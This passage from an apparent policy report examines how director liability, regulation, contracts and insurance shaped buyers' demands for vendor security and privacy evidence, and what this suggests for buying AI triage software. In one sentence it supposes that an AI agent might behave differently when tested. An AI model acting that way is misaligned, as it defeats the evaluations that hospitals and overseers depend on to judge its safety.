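| SolarWinds (software) | Customers' systems, 2020 | Dismissed in 2022, upheld in 2023 | None |

In the Wyndham case, the shareholder had first asked the board to sue, and the board refused. A federal court in New Jersey applied the business judgment rule to the refusal, noting that the directors had discussed the attacks at fourteen meetings. Target's board appointed a special litigation committee, which spent almost two years considering whether to sue and advised against it. The shareholders did not oppose the dismissal that followed.

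Home Depot's case is closest to a failure to act on a known problem. The directors knew the company's card security was out of date and had approved a plan to fix it, but criminals used a vendor's stolen login to break in before the work was finished. The federal judge in Georgia thought the plan was probably too slow, but held that a slow plan was not bad faith. The later settlement included changes to the company's security governance as well as the fees.

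Yahoo is the only one of the six whose directors and officers settled for a substantial sum. The shareholders accused Yahoo's leaders of hiding the 2014 breach for about two years, during which they agreed to sell the business to Verizon. After the breaches became public, Verizon cut its price by $350 million. The cut made the company's loss easy to measure, and hiding a breach is much closer to bad faith than having weak security. The case gives directors a reason to disclose a breach promptly, but hardly any to ask a vendor for an audit report.

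The intruders were in the guest database of Starwood, a hotel chain Marriott had bought in 2016. The Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was becoming more important to governance, but it dismissed the case because the shareholders had not shown that the directors knowingly let Marriott break the law, and because Marriott was itself the victim of a crime. The shareholders had relied partly on industry security standards. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella list violating such a standard among the bad outcomes that do not break positive law. By that reasoning, a company could fail the card networks' audit and lose its right to accept cards without giving shareholders an oversight claim.

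### SolarWinds

Companies and governments used SolarWinds' Orion software to manage their computer networks, which required giving it deep access to them. Russian hackers got into the system where SolarWinds built Orion and hid malicious code in routine updates, which customers then installed. SolarWinds said up to 18,000 customers were affected, and the victims included the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The company's share price fell by almost 40%.

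The shareholders' complaint said that the SolarWinds board had paid very little attention to cybersecurity. The full board did not discuss it once in the 26 months between the company's listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack. Two committees were responsible for the subject. One heard a briefing from managers in February 2019 and planned a follow-up for the next January, but never held it. The other allegedly never discussed cybersecurity, although the company later produced minutes that showed a discussion in April 2020. The password "solarwinds123" had been in use since at least 2017. An outsider warned the IT team about it in November 2019, but nobody told the directors.

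Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022). Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is "mission critical" for online service providers, whose customers have to trust them with access. He gave three reasons why that did not save the claim:

- The company had broken no positive law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, had issued guidance in 2018, but it concerned what companies tell investors and not how they protect their systems. The stock exchange's cybersecurity guide did not bind anyone.
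- The board had a reporting system, since it had given the subject to two working committees. In Glasscock's words, "a subpar reporting system" between a committee and the board is not an utter failure to have one.
- No red flag had reached the directors. The February briefing described cyberattacks as a general threat and did not ask the board to do anything, and the directors had never heard of the password.

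Glasscock left open whether the Caremark duty extends to business risk at all. He wrote that no Delaware case had imposed liability for business risk alone, but that one could imagine an extreme case of bad faith that would. NACD's article on AI oversight, by three lawyers at Katten, gives a firmer reading, in which failing to oversee ordinary business risk supports a claim only if it also breaks positive law. Glasscock also doubted that a board's neglect is closely enough connected to harm that outside criminals cause. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023) upheld the dismissal in a two-page order that adopted his reasons.

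Stuhlmiller and Mammarella looked at 21 rulings on oversight claims after the Blue Bell decision of 2019. Shareholders won five, all involving some kind of regulatory violation, and only one of those wins came in the last 12 rulings. The two lawyers suggest that wins may have become rarer because boards had improved their procedures. If so, the duty changed what boards do, but the change the lawyers describe is to the company's own policies.

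SolarWinds was the vendor, so the ruling shows how little pressure the Caremark duty puts on the boards of companies that buyers want evidence from. An AI vendor's directors could not rely on all of the ruling. Glasscock doubted the connection between the board and the harm because hackers had come between them, and no hacker is involved when triage software misses sepsis. But the directors could still argue that the software's errors broke no law.

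SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle a suit by investors who said it had misled them about its security. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security. A federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case in 2024 but let it continue over a security statement on the company's website, which customers could read when deciding whether to buy. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Vendors could conclude from this that they should make such statements accurate, or that they should publish fewer of them.

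### Rules that name the board or the supplier

Bank regulators told boards to deal with supplier security long before any of these suits. In 2001, US banking agencies issued guidelines that require a bank's board, or a board committee, to approve the bank's information security programme. The bank must also choose service providers with care, require them by contract to protect customer data and, where the risk justifies it, check that they do. A bank that asked a data centre for a SAS 70 report in 2005 could have been following these guidelines, and its directors would have answered to bank examiners rather than shareholders.

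New York's financial regulator extended this approach in a cybersecurity rule that took effect in March 2017. Each covered company's head of information security must report to the board in writing at least once a year. Since March 2019, companies have also had to set minimum security practices for their vendors and check those vendors before and during the contract. A covered company that fails to check its vendors breaks positive law. A board that knew its company had no such checks and did nothing would be in a much worse position than SolarWinds' directors.

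The SEC's July 2023 rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Each year, companies must also describe how the board oversees cyber risk and disclose whether they have a process for managing cyber risks from service providers. The rules don't require such a process, but few boards would want to tell investors that they lack one.

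European rules go further. The NIS2 directive requires managers in energy, transport, health care and other sectors to approve and oversee their organisation's cybersecurity measures, including supply chain security, and they can be held liable for failures. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline. DORA, a regulation for the financial sector, has applied since January 2025 and makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. If a vendor supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial firm the right to inspect and audit the vendor.

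DORA comes closest to linking directors' duties to demands on vendors, because the law itself specifies what must be demanded. It arrived more than a decade after SOC 2.

### Which causes came first

By 2011, buyers were already demanding SAS 70 reports so widely that the AICPA had to replace them. The suits against the directors of Wyndham, Target and the others came later, so they can't explain that demand. Directors could in principle have been acting on the 1996 Caremark decision, but Halterman's account of the period mentions boards and not liability. The demand before 2011 came from financial reporting law, bank regulators, the card networks and buyers who needed some way to compare data centres.

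The causes are harder to separate after 2014, when large breaches, suits against directors, cyber insurers' questions and new rules all arrived within a few years. KPMG's UK figures help a little. The number of reports grew quickly between 2021 and 2023, while Delaware courts were dismissing the Marriott and SolarWinds cases, and many of the companies behind those reports had no reason to care about Delaware law. About 60% of the reports were for the financial sector, where regulators ask most about suppliers. But about half of all the reports followed an international standard for financial controls, so that 60% share partly reflects ordinary accounting needs.

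The record does not give exact percentages, but it suggests that regulation explains most of the demand in finance, that contracts explain nearly all of it in card payments, and that most vendors elsewhere get a SOC 2 report because they lose sales without one. Lawsuits against directors probably explain a small share. They may have made boards more willing to fund supplier checks that security staff already wanted, but companies were making such checks before the suits and kept making them when the suits failed.

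### What a SOC 2 report covers, and who pays

A SOC 2 report has three main parts: a description of the vendor's system, a signed statement by the vendor's managers that the description is fair and the controls are suitable, and an accountant's opinion on both. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls would work if people followed them. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also judges whether the controls did work over a period, usually some months, and lists the tests and their results. A buyer who reads only the first page of a Type 2 report misses these results, which would distinguish a good vendor from a poor one.

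The vendor's managers decide which of its services the report covers and which subjects it addresses. Security is now compulsory, while availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy are optional. The vendor hires and pays the accounting firm, which therefore has a commercial reason not to be the strictest in the market. But accountants must follow professional standards and stay independent, and a firm with a reputation to protect may well resist this pressure.

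The pressure has grown because software companies now sell tools that collect the evidence automatically. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes dozens of these companies, some of which promise results in weeks or even hours and send their clients to networks of small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that five reports from some firms could be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms. The tool vendors answer, correctly, that they make the reports cheaper and easier to get, but this also worries the accountants.

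Many vendors want the report only because a contract requires it, and a cheap one may satisfy the contract. KPMG's US firm ties the spread of the tools to "the pressure to obtain a SOC 2 report". Buyers' demand therefore helped create a supply of weak evidence, because buyers usually required a report but seldom specified what it had to show.

The AICPA has responded by tightening peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timetables, will often pull about five SOC 2 engagements from different partners and compare them, looking for identical tests and risk assessments. AICPA staff also planned, from June 2026, to contact review teams before they examined firms with SOC 2 work. But a firm undergoes peer review only once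 every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a buyer may rely on a bad report long before a reviewer sees it.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that sold automated compliance reports, of faking them. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, claimed that the company produced false evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and used accounting firms that approved reports without real checks. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reported that Delve had been valued at $300 million and that the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed it from its directory. The founders denied the accusations and called them a "coordinated smear campaign". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed similarities between its reports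 to standard industry templates.

The public accusations against Delve rest largely on one pseudonymous writer's material, so they remain allegations. But the accountants had already warned about identical reports across the industry, and the weakness DeepDelver described would still exist even if Delve were cleared.

Several of Delve's clients sell AI products, including Lovable, whose software writes applications from a user's description, and 11x, which makes AI sales agents. Inc. reported that both were moving to rival compliance platforms, presumably because their customers still ask for compliance reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

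Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* makes a similar point about managers of employee benefit plans, for whom collecting a report without interpreting it may not be enough. The federal law ERISA holds them to a stricter standard than the Caremark duty. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company face less legal risk, because believing a faked report is not bad faith.

Buyers can get more reliable evidence when a false statement carries a heavy penalty. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from contractors who bill it dishonestly, and it rewards whistleblowers who report them. In November 2026, in a case started by a whistleblower, two related suppliers agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had not met the cybersecurity terms of their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA (Smoak 2026, *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*).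 A private hospital that received a false statement from a vendor could sue for breach of contract or fraud, but it would have to prove its own losses, and the vendor's employees would have much less reason to tell the hospital the truth.

### Whether audited vendors have fewer breaches

Counting breaches would not settle whether the reports work. Schoenfeld finds that technology-dependent companies are more likely to get SOC audits, so audited companies are also more attractive targets and could suffer more breaches than others even if the audits helped. A company with good monitoring may also discover breaches that a careless one misses.

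A fair study would compare similar vendors before and after their first SOC 2 Type 2 report, and would separate thorough reports from template ones. The reports are confidential, so outside researchers would struggle to tell which are thorough. Until someone does such a study, the case for the reports rests on the plausible idea that vendors fix some of their faults while preparing for an audit. Target's case shows that a company can be breached soon after passing an assessment under the card industry's standard, but one case can't show how many breaches the standard has prevented.

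### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like a company that rented space in a data centre in 2005, the hospital group buying triage software depends on a system it can't see into and would like a simple way to compare vendors. If enough hospitals make an AI safety report a condition of purchase, vendors will supply one, as data centre operators did. The security record suggests that vendors will also choose what the report covers unless someone else does. The card networks wrote their own list of security requirements and could enforce it. The nearest equivalent for US hospitals would be a very large payer such as Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, which could make test results a condition of payment.

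The comparison is weaker on what an auditor can check. Many security controls are items on a list. An accountant can sample employees who left the vendor and see whether someone closed their accounts, and the result will be much the same for every customer. A model has no such list. The triage software may do well on one hospital's patients and badly on another's, and its answers may shift if nurses write their notes differently. If the vendor changes the underlying model in June, a report covering January to May describes a version that has been replaced.

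Processing integrity seems to be the SOC 2 subject closest to the sepsis question, but an auditor assessing it asks whether the system processes data as its designers specified. The triage software could do that and still rate a dying patient as able to wait. State of AI, an unsigned reference site, quotes the audit firm Linford & Co as saying that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI", only on the controls around it. The AICPA has proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, and KPMG expects the revised criteria to cover AI. An auditor could then confirm that the vendor tests each new version of its software before release. That would be useful, but the hospital would still need to see how many sepsis cases the software missed in those tests.

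AI evidence is in one respect easier to get than security evidence. A hospital can't test a vendor's internal access controls, but it can run the triage software on its own past patients and count the errors, so it may not need the vendor's auditor to judge how reliable a risk score is. That advantage largely disappears with an AI agent that might behave differently when tested, because the hospital would then depend on evidence from whoever built the model.

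Security failures are also easier to notice. Stolen card numbers turn up for sale, and breach disclosure laws force companies to tell the people affected. Buyers had repeated public disasters to learn from. By contrast, a model that rates some patients too low may cause deaths that look like ordinary bad luck, and a hospital that never compares its outcomes with the software's ratings would have no scandal to prompt it to question the vendor.

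## How buyers came to demand privacy evidence from vendors

A company that gives personal data to an outside firm can rarely see what the firm does with it. Privacy is a fairer test of directors' duties than security, because shareholders recovered far more money in a suit over privacy. In that suit, Meta, formerly Facebook, received $190 million from its directors' insurers after app developers misused data on Facebook's users. The developers were not vendors that Facebook paid, but Facebook was in much the same position as a buyer because it had promised to protect people's data and depended on other firms to keep that promise.

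### The Meta case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy. Facebook settled, and the FTC's order became final on 27 July 2012. The order required Facebook to get users' permission before sharing their data and to have an outside auditor assess its privacy practices every two years (EPIC 2018). SolarWinds' shareholders lost partly because that company had broken no positive law, whereas Facebook's shareholders could point to a government order that bound Facebook by name.

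Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, got its data from the developer of a quiz app called "thisisyourdigitallife". The app collected data on its users and their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Facebook discovered in 2015 that the developer had sold the data, according to Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018), but the scandal did not break until March 2018. The FTC announced an investigation that month, and the first shareholder sued in April.

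In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had violated the 2012 order. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, blaming the company's advertising business and accusing Facebook of allowing "pay-for-play data harvesting by developers" (Chopra, 2019). If he was right, closer checks on developers would have cost Facebook money, and directors' fear of liability would have had to outweigh the lost revenue for the company to adopt them.

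The shareholders accused Meta's leaders of failing to make the company obey the 2012 order. They also claimed that the board had overpaid the FTC to protect Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, from personal liability. They sought about $8 billion to cover the fines and legal costs. The defendants denied these claims. According to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, they said that Facebook had robust operations to protect user data and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived it.

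The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025) shows how much work the suit took. Shareholders first obtained 33,888 pages of company records. After the court refused to dismiss the main claims in May 2023, they gathered more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses. Four attempts at mediation failed. The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the next morning the two sides accepted a mediator's settlement proposal, before Zuckerberg testified.

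The directors' insurers paid the whole $190 million, which Insurance Journal put at 3% of the damages sought, using a lower estimate of at least $7 billion. The court approved the settlement on 7 April 2026, according to MLex's *Delaware court approves $190 million Facebook settlement with shareholders* (2026). Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* reports that the shareholders' lawyers received about $53.6 million in fees and $4.4 million in expenses. That would leave Meta about $132 million.

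CalSTRS, the California teachers' pension fund that helped lead the case, calls it the second-largest settlement of its kind in the Court of Chancery. But nobody outside the negotiations knows how much of the money was for poor oversight and how much for the claim that the board had shielded Zuckerberg. Directors who overpay to protect a colleague favour that colleague over the company, which is a more familiar kind of disloyalty than failing to check on developers. The trial stopped early, so there was no ruling. DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025) concludes that the limits of oversight liability remain unsettled.

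### Whether the settlement reached developers

Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) lists four changes that the company agreed to make:

- The whistleblower programme will refer explicitly to privacy violations, and a board committee will receive a summary of the privacy issues that employees report every quarter.
- Directors will have their own code of conduct.
- Zuckerberg will no longer help decide whether a director has a conflict of interest.
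- The chief legal officer must approve executives' plans for selling shares.

None of these changes mentions app developers, phone makers or vendors. The existing whistleblower programme accepts reports from people outside Meta, so a developer's employee could reveal a misuse of data, but Meta does not have to ask developers for anything.

The FTC's 2019 settlement required Facebook to cut off developers that would not certify that they followed its policies, or that could not justify their need for particular data. It also required a privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC thus changed what Facebook demanded of outside firms six years before the shareholders settled. But a certification is only the developer's own statement. The developer that sold data to Cambridge Analytica had given Facebook a written assurance that it had deleted the data, and Zuckerberg later told Congress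 that accepting that assurance had been a mistake.

### Why the privacy assessments missed the violations

The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and reached a favourable overall conclusion each time. The last assessment covered February 2015 to February 2017, the period in which Facebook discovered the sale of user data to Cambridge Analytica. *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (Associated Press, 2018) quotes PwC's finding that the privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". It was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

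The 2013 assessment had found a closely related problem. Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data so that they could build its features into their devices. According to Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018), PwC tested the partnerships with Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones and found "limited evidence" that Facebook had monitored whether these firms followed its data policies. PwC treated this as an exception in a positive report. The public version left the passage out, according to TheWrap's *Facebook Failed to Monitor How Device Makers Accessed User Data*. People learned of it only in November 2018, from a letter Facebook had sent to a senator. Facebook said it had since dealt with the problem, but gave no date.

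An assessor had noticed that Facebook wasn't checking its partners, but Facebook went on to make similar deals with dozens of other phone makers. The assessment's positive overall conclusion made that finding easy to overlook.

Facebook also decided what PwC would measure. In letters to the FTC, Facebook (2015) describes a privacy programme built on nine "assertions", or statements of what the programme achieves, and 61 supporting controls. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, argues that this made the assessments circular, because management claimed to have a reasonable programme and the assessor certified it on the basis of that claim. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar. The accounting profession already had a detailed set of privacy principles, but Facebook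 and Google used their own checklists.

Assessors could also accept thin evidence. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* explains that an assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy often counts as evidence. In Gray's example, an assessor might confirm that a password rule exists, while a stricter auditor would try to create an account with a weak password. Gray worked from heavily redacted reports, so PwC may have tested more than the public versions show.

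In 2015 and 2017, FTC staff wrote to Facebook to ask how the assessments covered companies it had bought. PwC replied that it had left independently run affiliates out of its assessment because the order covered only Facebook. It addressed the reply to Facebook, its client, which passed it on to the FTC. Staff did not ask about app developers in these letters.

A stricter assessment of Facebook alone might still have missed the sale. The app collected the data through a channel that Facebook had opened to developers, and the sale happened afterwards, outside Facebook's systems. To find it, someone would have had to inspect the developer's records. Facebook's terms gave it the right to audit apps, but Sandy Parakilas, who had worked on developers' compliance at Facebook, told the *Guardian* in 2018 that the company did not use that right.

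The shareholders' lawyers thought PwC's work mattered enough to name the firm as a defendant in August 2018 and to question one of its staff years later. But PwC, which had given a reassuring opinion, paid nothing in this case. It was not among the defendants who settled, and the settlement bars Meta and shareholders suing on its behalf from bringing the same claims against the company's auditors and consultants.

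PwC's favourable opinions did not get the case against the directors dismissed, although it would probably have continued anyway because of the claim about the $5 billion payment. KPMG's report on AmSouth had helped the bank's directors much more in *Stone v. Ritter*.

The FTC changed the rules for assessors in 2019. Assessors must now gather and test evidence themselves rather than rely primarily on management's statements, and the FTC must approve each assessor. An assessor working under these rules found significant "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's response to the order, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Facebook was rebuilding its programme at the time, so some of those gaps may have been new. Still, the change suggests that a regulator can get franker evidence by controlling who does the assessment and how. Gray had also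 proposed making the board of directors responsible for the assessments, which would have tied the evidence to directors' duties.

### A demand written into European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For example, a hospital is usually a controller and its software vendor a processor.

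Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data as the law requires. The two must sign a contract that, among other things, requires the processor to give the controller all the information needed to show compliance, and to allow and contribute to audits, including inspections. The processor also needs the controller's permission before passing data to another processor, which must accept the same duties. Violating these rules can cost either side up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

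The rule on further processors matters for AI because many vendors use models developed by other companies. If the hospital group ran an emergency department in Ireland and its triage vendor sent patient records to the model's developer, the vendor would need the hospital's permission and a contract holding the developer to the same data protection terms the vendor had accepted. The vendor would remain liable to the hospital if the developer broke those terms.

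A vendor with thousands of customers can't negotiate a separate contract with each, so vendors wrote standard data-processing agreements that restate Article 28 of the GDPR and attached them to their ordinary terms. The European Commission published its own model clauses in 2021. Almost every business software vendor that sells in Europe now offers such an agreement, even to customers whose directors have never considered privacy.

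Large vendors also limited the right to audit. Cloud providers' agreements commonly say that an independent firm audits the vendor, and that the customer can read the report and may ask for more only if the report does not satisfy the law. This is practical, since a data centre could not admit every customer's inspectors, but it largely replaces the right to inspect with a right to read a SOC 2 report or similar certificate.

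Customers and vendors usually keep audits confidential, so nobody has a reliable count of them. The best available evidence is a 2019 survey of privacy staff by the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the accounting firm EY. Nearly all respondents relied on assurances in the contract to check their vendors. Only about a quarter carried out on-site audits, and some of those may have inspected just one or two of their hundreds of vendors. In 2023 Europe's data protection authorities reported that public bodies often struggled to negotiate with large cloud providers, which makes frequent inspections unlikely.

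Regulators enforce the contract terms that Article 28 of the GDPR requires. In 2022 France's data protection authority fined Dedalus Biologie, which sells software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after a leak exposed the medical data of almost 500,000 people. The violations included poor security and contracts that lacked those terms. The laboratories could have noticed the missing terms by reading their contracts, but finding the security flaws would have required a technical inspection.

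American hospitals have a weaker version of the same rule. The federal health privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a written contract with any vendor that handles patient information for it. The US Department of Health and Human Services says hospitals need not monitor how their vendors carry out the contract, but must act if they learn of a serious breach. This closely resembles the Caremark duty's rule on red flags, and it gives hospitals the same reason not to look closely for breaches.

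### The TRUSTe seal and adverse selection

Some websites paid for privacy evidence though no law required it. TRUSTe, founded in 1997, sold a seal that a site could display to show that its privacy practices met TRUSTe's standards. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

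Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with SiteAdvisor's safety ratings for roughly half a million popular websites. SiteAdvisor used automated tests that visited sites, downloaded their files and signed up for their mailing lists. A site counted as untrustworthy if, for example, it spread harmful software or sent large amounts of junk email. About 5% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with about 2.5% of those without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which have more opportunities to harm users.

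Economists call this adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust the shop. An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains much more, since the seal may persuade people to sign up. If the certifier checks carefully, the dishonest site fails or has to change its behaviour. But if the checks are light, it can buy the seal as easily as an honest site can, and has more reason to. Dishonest sites are then more common among sites with the seal than on the web as a whole, so a visitor who trusts the seal is worse off than one who ignores it.

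Edelman's data also included BBBOnline, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau with somewhat stricter requirements. Sites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than others. This result doesn't prove that strictness made the difference, but it fits the theory.

Edelman's measure of trust differed from what TRUSTe certified. The seal concerned a site's privacy practices, and a site could honestly disclose that it shared email addresses and still flood visitors with junk mail. But most visitors probably did not read the seal that narrowly. The FTC later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000.

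AI safety certificates could fail in the same way. An established health records company might sell its triage software without a certificate, while a start-up whose software had done poorly in private tests could badly need one. If a certifier asked only for documents, the start-up would be more likely to get certified. Hospitals that favoured certified software would then choose worse software on average.

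If every hospital required the certificate, every vendor would get one. Certified vendors would then no longer be worse than the rest, but hospitals could not use the certificate to identify safer software. Data-processing agreements already have this limitation, because careful and careless vendors sign much the same terms.

### What produced the evidence

European vendors rewrote their contracts because of Article 28 of the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. That was seven years before the Meta case reached trial, and the article applies to companies that no shareholder could sue in Delaware. The FTC required the assessments of Facebook and, later, the certificates from developers. Websites bought TRUSTe's seal to reassure their visitors. The shareholders' suit against Meta was large, but it did not require evidence from any outside firm.

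The suit could still strengthen a demand that a regulator has already made. Meta's directors were exposed to liability largely because the company had allegedly failed to do what the FTC ordered. Where no such order exists, the settlement mainly gives directors a reason to obey their regulators and to avoid protecting the chief executive at the company's expense.

The law quickly led to contracts almost everywhere, but most of the evidence behind them was weak, consisting largely of promises, self-issued certificates, and audits against standards that the audited company had chosen. The main exception was the 2019 FTC settlement, which gave the regulator control over the choice of assessor and required independent testing. A law that told hospitals to buy triage software only from vendors offering "sufficient guarantees" of safety would probably get them signed assurances within a year or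 two, but not independent figures on how often the software misses sepsis.

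## What insurers ask, price and exclude

Insurers pay for most shareholder settlements, including all $190 million of Meta's, so a director's legal duty creates little financial pressure unless insurers add some. If an insurer absorbs the cost of a failure, directors have less reason to prevent one. But it could instead charge careless companies more, ask questions before selling a policy, or refuse to cover certain risks. An insurer that did this for AI could ask for a vendor's test results even if the board had never thought to.

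### How directors' insurance works

A listed company typically buys one policy with three parts, known as Sides A, B and C (Baker and Griffith, 2007, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*). Side A pays for individual directors and officers when the company can't legally cover them. Side B reimburses the company when it does cover them. Side C pays the company's own costs when shareholders sue it directly.

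Side A matters most for a Caremark claim. Delaware lets a company pay a director's legal fees in a derivative suit, but not the settlement, since the company would be paying itself. The company may, however, buy insurance that covers the settlement. If deaths linked to the triage software led to a derivative settlement, the hospital group's directors would therefore depend on Side A to pay it.

Each policy has a limit. In a 2005 survey that Baker and Griffith cite, small listed companies typically had more than $20 million of cover and large ones more than $100 million. Legal fees use up part of the limit. At an industry conference the two researchers attended, lawyers and claims managers agreed that fees came to at least a quarter of a typical class-action settlement.

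Policies also exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit, but usually only after a court has made a final ruling that the misconduct happened. A settlement produces no such ruling, so directors accused of bad faith have a strong reason to settle while the insurer is still paying.

Most policies last a year and cover claims made during that year, whenever the conduct took place. A hospital group that bought its triage software in 2024 could therefore lose cover for the purchase if its insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal and someone sues after that. Renewal is the insurer's main opportunity to ask questions and change the terms.

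### An illustration of what one director stands to lose

A director's expected personal cost is the chance of a serious failure, times the chance that a suit over it survives, times the chance that the payment is uninsured, times the amount. The values below are assumptions for a hospital group with ten directors.

| Factor | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chance that the triage software causes a disaster this year | 2% |
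| Chance that a shareholder suit over it survives | 10% |
| Chance that the directors have to pay themselves | 1% |
| One director's share of a $50 million settlement | $5 million |

The director's expected cost is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $100 a year. Without insurance it would be $10,000, so insurance reduces it by 99%.

Even 1% may be too high for the third factor. Baker and Griffith cite a 2006 study which found that outside directors, those who are not also managers, had personally paid after a trial only once since 1980. Directors of WorldCom and Enron did pay some of their own money in settlements, after two of the largest accounting frauds in US history. The same study concluded that a suit mainly threatens outside directors with lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputation. The formula leaves out these harms, which could easily matter more to a director than $100.

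Now suppose that an independent test of the software, and the repairs that followed, would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Each director would save $50 a year in expected costs, or $5,000 if they had no insurance. The insurer's expected payout would fall from $99,000 a year (0.02 × 0.10 × 0.99 × $50 million) to $49,500. To pass this difference on in full, the insurer would have to charge a hospital group that skipped the test $49,500 a year more than one that did it.

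That difference would make a cheap test worth buying, but the company pays the premium, and a large hospital group would hardly notice $49,500. The directors' own incentive would stay at $50 unless they had to pay the extra premium themselves, at $4,950 each. The insurer would also have to know that tested software fails half as often. WTW (2025), an insurance broker, says scarce claims data is an obstacle to pricing AI risk accurately.

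### Baker and Griffith's interviews

Neither prices nor policy terms are public, so it is hard to study whether insurers pass the cost back in practice. Baker and Griffith therefore interviewed 41 people in the trade between late 2004 and early 2006. Just over half were underwriters, the staff who decide whether to insure a company and at what price. The rest were actuaries, brokers, lawyers, claims staff and the corporate managers who buy the policies.

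The researchers started with contacts from a trade association and followed their referrals, so the sample wasn't random. They thought it was large enough because two insurers, AIG and Chubb, wrote more than half of the primary cover, and because the market relied on the personal connections of a few brokerage firms. To counter bias, they interviewed people on every side of the deal, and their accounts were mostly consistent.

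The underwriters said they tried to price each company's insurance according to its risk and examined its governance closely. They cared more about "culture" and "character" than about formal structures. If their prices reflected these judgments, badly governed companies would pay more and the law would keep some of its deterrent effect. But an underwriter judging the character of a hospital group's executives would learn little from a test of the group's triage software.

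Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) reports that insurers did not monitor governance while the policy ran or manage defence costs once a claim arose. Insurance Journal (2007) contrasts this with property and workers' compensation insurers, which make their cover depend on steps to prevent losses. Baker and Griffith's explanation is partly that managers buy the cover for their own benefit. An insurer's demand for vendor tests would inconvenience the executives who would have to accept it, and they can choose another insurer.

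A later book by the same two researchers, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, found that insurers do not actually charge premiums that vary with risk, according to *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on the book. In the interviews, underwriters may therefore have described what they tried to do more than what they achieved.

Recent prices fit the later finding. Woodruff Sawyer (2025), a broker, reported that 70% of its listed clients were paying less at renewal in mid-2025, often regardless of how large their risk was. Prices rose by about 1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to data from the broker Gallagher in Snape's *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*, and insurers still had plenty of cover to sell. In this market, an insurer that charged a hospital group $49,500 extra for lacking a test would probably lose the customer.

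### What cyber insurers required

Cyber insurers, which cover losses from data breaches and ransomware, have been more demanding. As ransomware claims rose around 2020, insurers began to ask on their application forms whether a company required a second proof of identity at login, ran software that watches each computer for attacks, kept offline backups and had rehearsed its response to a breach. They could charge a company without these controls more or refuse to insure it.

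The answers could also affect a policy after it was issued. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had misstated its use of the second login check. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

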